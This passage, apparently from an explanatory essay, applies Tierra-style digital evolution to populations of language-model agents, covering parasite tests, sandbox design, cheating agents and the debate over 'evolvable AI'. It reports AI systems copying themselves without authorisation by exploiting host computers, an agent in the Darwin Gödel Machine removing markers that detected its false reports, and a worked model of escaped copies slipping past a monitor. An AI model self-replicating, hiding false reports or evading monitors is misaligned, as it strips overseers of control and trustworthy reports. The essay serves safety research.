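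For agents, the equivalent record would include the full prompt, memory file and model version, the parent's identity, the tools called and the tokens used. It would also need everything the agent read, because an agent can pick up a habit from a stranger's message as well as from its parent. Asking agents to explain their behavior would be quicker, but Najarro and colleagues warn that such reports are unreliable on their own and should be checked against other evidence.

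### Growing a suspected parasite alone and with hosts

Ray grew 0045aaa alone and then with its hosts, and he switched variation off for his ecological experiments.

Consider a population of agents that share a library of code. They earn units by solving programming tasks and spend them on tokens. The system removes agents that run out of units, and copies the prompt and memory of those that double their starting sum. Most agents write tools for the library, but one lineage, K, only calls tools that others wrote. K is spreading. An experimenter could adapt Ray's method to test whether it is a parasite:

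1. Save the library, along with the prompts and memory files of K and several tool-writers.
2. Switch variation off by giving offspring exact copies and restoring every agent's saved memory after each task.
3. Run K alone with the usual tasks and an empty library.
4. Run K alone with the saved library.
5. Run the tool-writers alone, then with K.
6. Run the tool-writers with self-sufficient rivals that are as numerous and successful as K was.

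The experimenter should repeat each run, because agents do not behave identically every time. Suppose these are the average numbers of offspring per agent early in the runs, where a lineage grows if its number is above 1:

| Run | K | Tool-writers |
|---|---|---|
| K alone, empty library | 0.3 | – |
| K alone, saved library | 1.6 | – |
| Tool-writers alone | – | 1.3 |
| Tool-writers with K | 1.5 | 1.1 |
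| Tool-writers with self-sufficient rivals | – | 1.1 |

In these invented results, K shrinks without the tools but grows with the saved library, so it depends on the tools but not immediately on living tool-writers. A longer run with changing tasks would show whether K declines once nobody updates the tools.

The tool-writers do worse with K than they do alone, but no worse than with self-sufficient rivals. K therefore harms them only by competing for tasks, much as 0045aaa harmed its hosts. If their number fell to 0.8 with K but stayed at 1.1 with the rivals, K would also be harming them in some other way, perhaps because its calls used the tool-writers' tokens.

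K is a parasite only if it also gives the tool-writers nothing in return. It might pay for the tools or report faults that the tool-writers then fix. The experimenter could block payments and fault reports in another run to see whether the tool-writers do worse.

If an isolation run is the only test, it can miss an exploiter or mistake a mutually dependent program for a parasite. Tierra's hyperparasite 0080gai could reproduce alone. Ray also cut two mutually dependent programs from the ancestor, and neither could reproduce alone, although neither was a parasite.

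Language-model agents add another difficulty: K's underlying model can probably write tools, whereas 0045aaa could not write a copy procedure during its lifetime. If K keeps its memory between tasks, it may survive the empty library by writing its own tools. The experimenter should therefore run the empty-library test both with and without memory resets. If K survives only without resets, it uses other agents' tools but does not need them, and removing its hosts would not eliminate it.

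The test therefore carries over in a changed form. With memory resets, it shows whether an agent's current behavior depends on others, not whether the agent could learn to work without them. Experimenters also cannot switch off variation completely without changing the agent, since most models choose their words partly at random and respond to the current conversation.

### Sealing the world

Ray gave three reasons for running Tierra on a virtual computer. Programs that evolved in real machine code might spread like viruses and be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. Tierra's programs were only data to the real computer. A virtual computer could also run on new hardware when the old machine became obsolete. Finally, real machine languages were so brittle that programs written in them might not evolve much. Ray noted that this last problem might make the first two irrelevant.

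The danger of spreading is greater for agents, because the Python code and English sentences they produce also work outside the experiment. Obsolescence is still a concern too, since a company may withdraw the model an experiment depends on. But brittleness is no longer a reason to use a special language, because a prompt usually still works after a word is changed. This makes agents easier to evolve, but it also removes an obstacle that might have stopped escaped machine-code programs from adapting.

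Hintze's sandbox had four main rules:

- An organism had no network access.
- It could not start other processes.
- It could write only to its own directory.
- It could not read other organisms' directories.

The sandbox also stopped any training that exceeded a time limit. These rules protected the host computer and made the experiment valid, because an offspring had to develop from the inherited text and could not copy its parent's model file.

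Agents that share a library cannot follow the fourth rule, so the designer has to isolate the whole population instead of each agent. If the language model runs on another company's servers, one connection must stay open, and it should pass through a program that allows only requests to the model. Tools that normally use websites need local copies of those sites. The sandbox must also withstand agents that look for faults in it. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers.

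This lesson carries over most strongly, though not every project follows it. Najarro and colleagues describe Spore.fun, whose agents act on social media and in blockchain-based markets with limited human intervention and may produce descendants that inherit part of their configuration. Spore.fun is interesting for research because it exposes agents to selection that no experimenter designed, but it lacks the protection that Ray considered most urgent.

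### Agents that know about cheating

Tierra's ancestor contained no information about parasites, so parasitism in Tierra had to come from mutation and selection. A language model has been trained on text about fraud, freeloading and perhaps Tierra itself, so an agent built on it can cheat on its first task. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier's point that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what fits the story. Cheating in an agent population may therefore be better evidence about the scenario and the model's training than about evolution.

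Repeating the run with parents chosen at random can answer this objection, but a single pair of runs is not enough. In a population of 20 with random parents, a habit that two agents pass on faithfully has a one in ten chance of eventually spreading to everyone by luck. Suppose cheating takes over in 14 of 20 runs when profit decides who reproduces. If it also takes over in 12 of 20 runs with random parents, selection adds little, but if it takes over in only 2, selection is the likely cause.

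Another objection to carrying these lessons over is that agents can revise their prompts with a purpose, while Tierra's bits flipped at random. Hintze compared a lineage in which a language model supplied random variation in a controller for a simple game with 30 simulated lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the same controller. After 25 steps, the controllers scored 0.875 with the model and 0.89 without it, so using a language model made little difference there.

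The same comparison would be less fair for prompts, because random changes to words often produce nonsense. A better control would have the model reword prompts without knowing how well they had performed. This would separate the effects of fluent writing from those of learning from past performance.

The waiting times from digital evolution do not carry over to language-model agents. Tierra's first parasite could appear only after a copying error with a chance of about 1 in 10,000, but an agent can decide to rely on others' tools as soon as it finds them. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour if it starts out rare, but inherited learning removes this limitation.

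Agents may also recognise that their world is artificial and treat theft or fraud as part of a game. To test for this, the experimenter can change the names, prices and story while keeping the rules the same. Behaviour that disappears in some versions probably depends on the presentation. Najarro and colleagues also ask that results in agent populations hold when incidental details change. But every version might look artificial to the agents, and sealing the world properly makes it look more artificial. Experiments in a sealed world therefore cannot establish how the same agents would behave outside it.

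### The dispute over "evolvable AI"

Müller, Szathmáry and Steels, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argued in April 2026 that AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution. Their argument counters the broader objection that AI development does not resemble natural evolution at all. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them.

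The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises why researchers are concerned about AI that evolves. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems escape control. AI systems can also pass on what they learn and improve by design. Any imperfect attempt to control their reproduction will favour variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want humans to have absolute, central control over reproduction. Their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, also proposes treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection to disfavour deception.

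The argument about control is sound, but control need not be perfect. Suppose each unauthorised copy of an agent makes five more, and a monitor deletes 90 per cent of the new copies. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, so the line dies out. A variant that the monitor catches only 70 per cent of the time leaves 1.5 successors and spreads. At this rate of copying, a monitor would be enough if it caught more than 80 per cent of the copies of every variant.

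The difficulty is unanticipated variants. If 100 copies escaped, they and their descendants would make about 1,000 copies before dying out. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a harder-to-catch variant, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one would appear. Agents that deliberately look for ways past the monitor could make this much more likely.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reject the comparison with natural selection. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people use foresight to choose traits such as obedience. But they agree that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

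Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. He classes it as breeding because people set the coding benchmarks that largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He says the same of open models that many users modify for different purposes, including harmful ones, because dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. In his view, intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance, and chess programs became far better players than people without becoming harder to control. But unlike chess programs, which can only choose moves, agents can often use the files and networks through which people control them.

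Boudry's distinction between breeding and blind selection matters for predictions about selfish AI. It matters much less for exploits, because breeding selects for what the breeder measures, which may not be what the breeder wants. Exploits evolved even when people set the criteria, as with Sims's falling creatures and the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers used to detect its false reports.

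Boudry reasonably argues that a Darwinian explanation of deception requires deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness to be heritable and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place. The comparison with random selection can test whether this is happening in a population of agents. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception currently reduces a model's success. This is true only of deception that the companies detect.

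Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the possible collapse of society justifies precautions before the evidence is complete. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they concede that this ability did not evolve. Such systems could begin to evolve if their copies carried memories or prompts that varied and affected how well the copies spread.

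Boudry doubts that even feral AIs would be catastrophic, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Digital evolution is less reassuring, since 12 of 20 populations in Stringmol died out after parasites appeared. Biologists may also underestimate how often parasites wipe out their hosts, because the hosts they can study today are the ones whose ancestors survived.

Some biologists worry more about dependence than escape. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as separate cells did when complex cells first evolved. If they did, selection could act on people and AI together, and growing a population of agents alone would leave out the people evolving with them.

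Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators need a measurable way to apply it. They propose assessing the whole agent system, not just the model. For a population of agents, such an assessment could measure how faithfully offspring inherit differences among their parents, how strongly those differences affect reproduction, and what share of new agents start without a person's approval.
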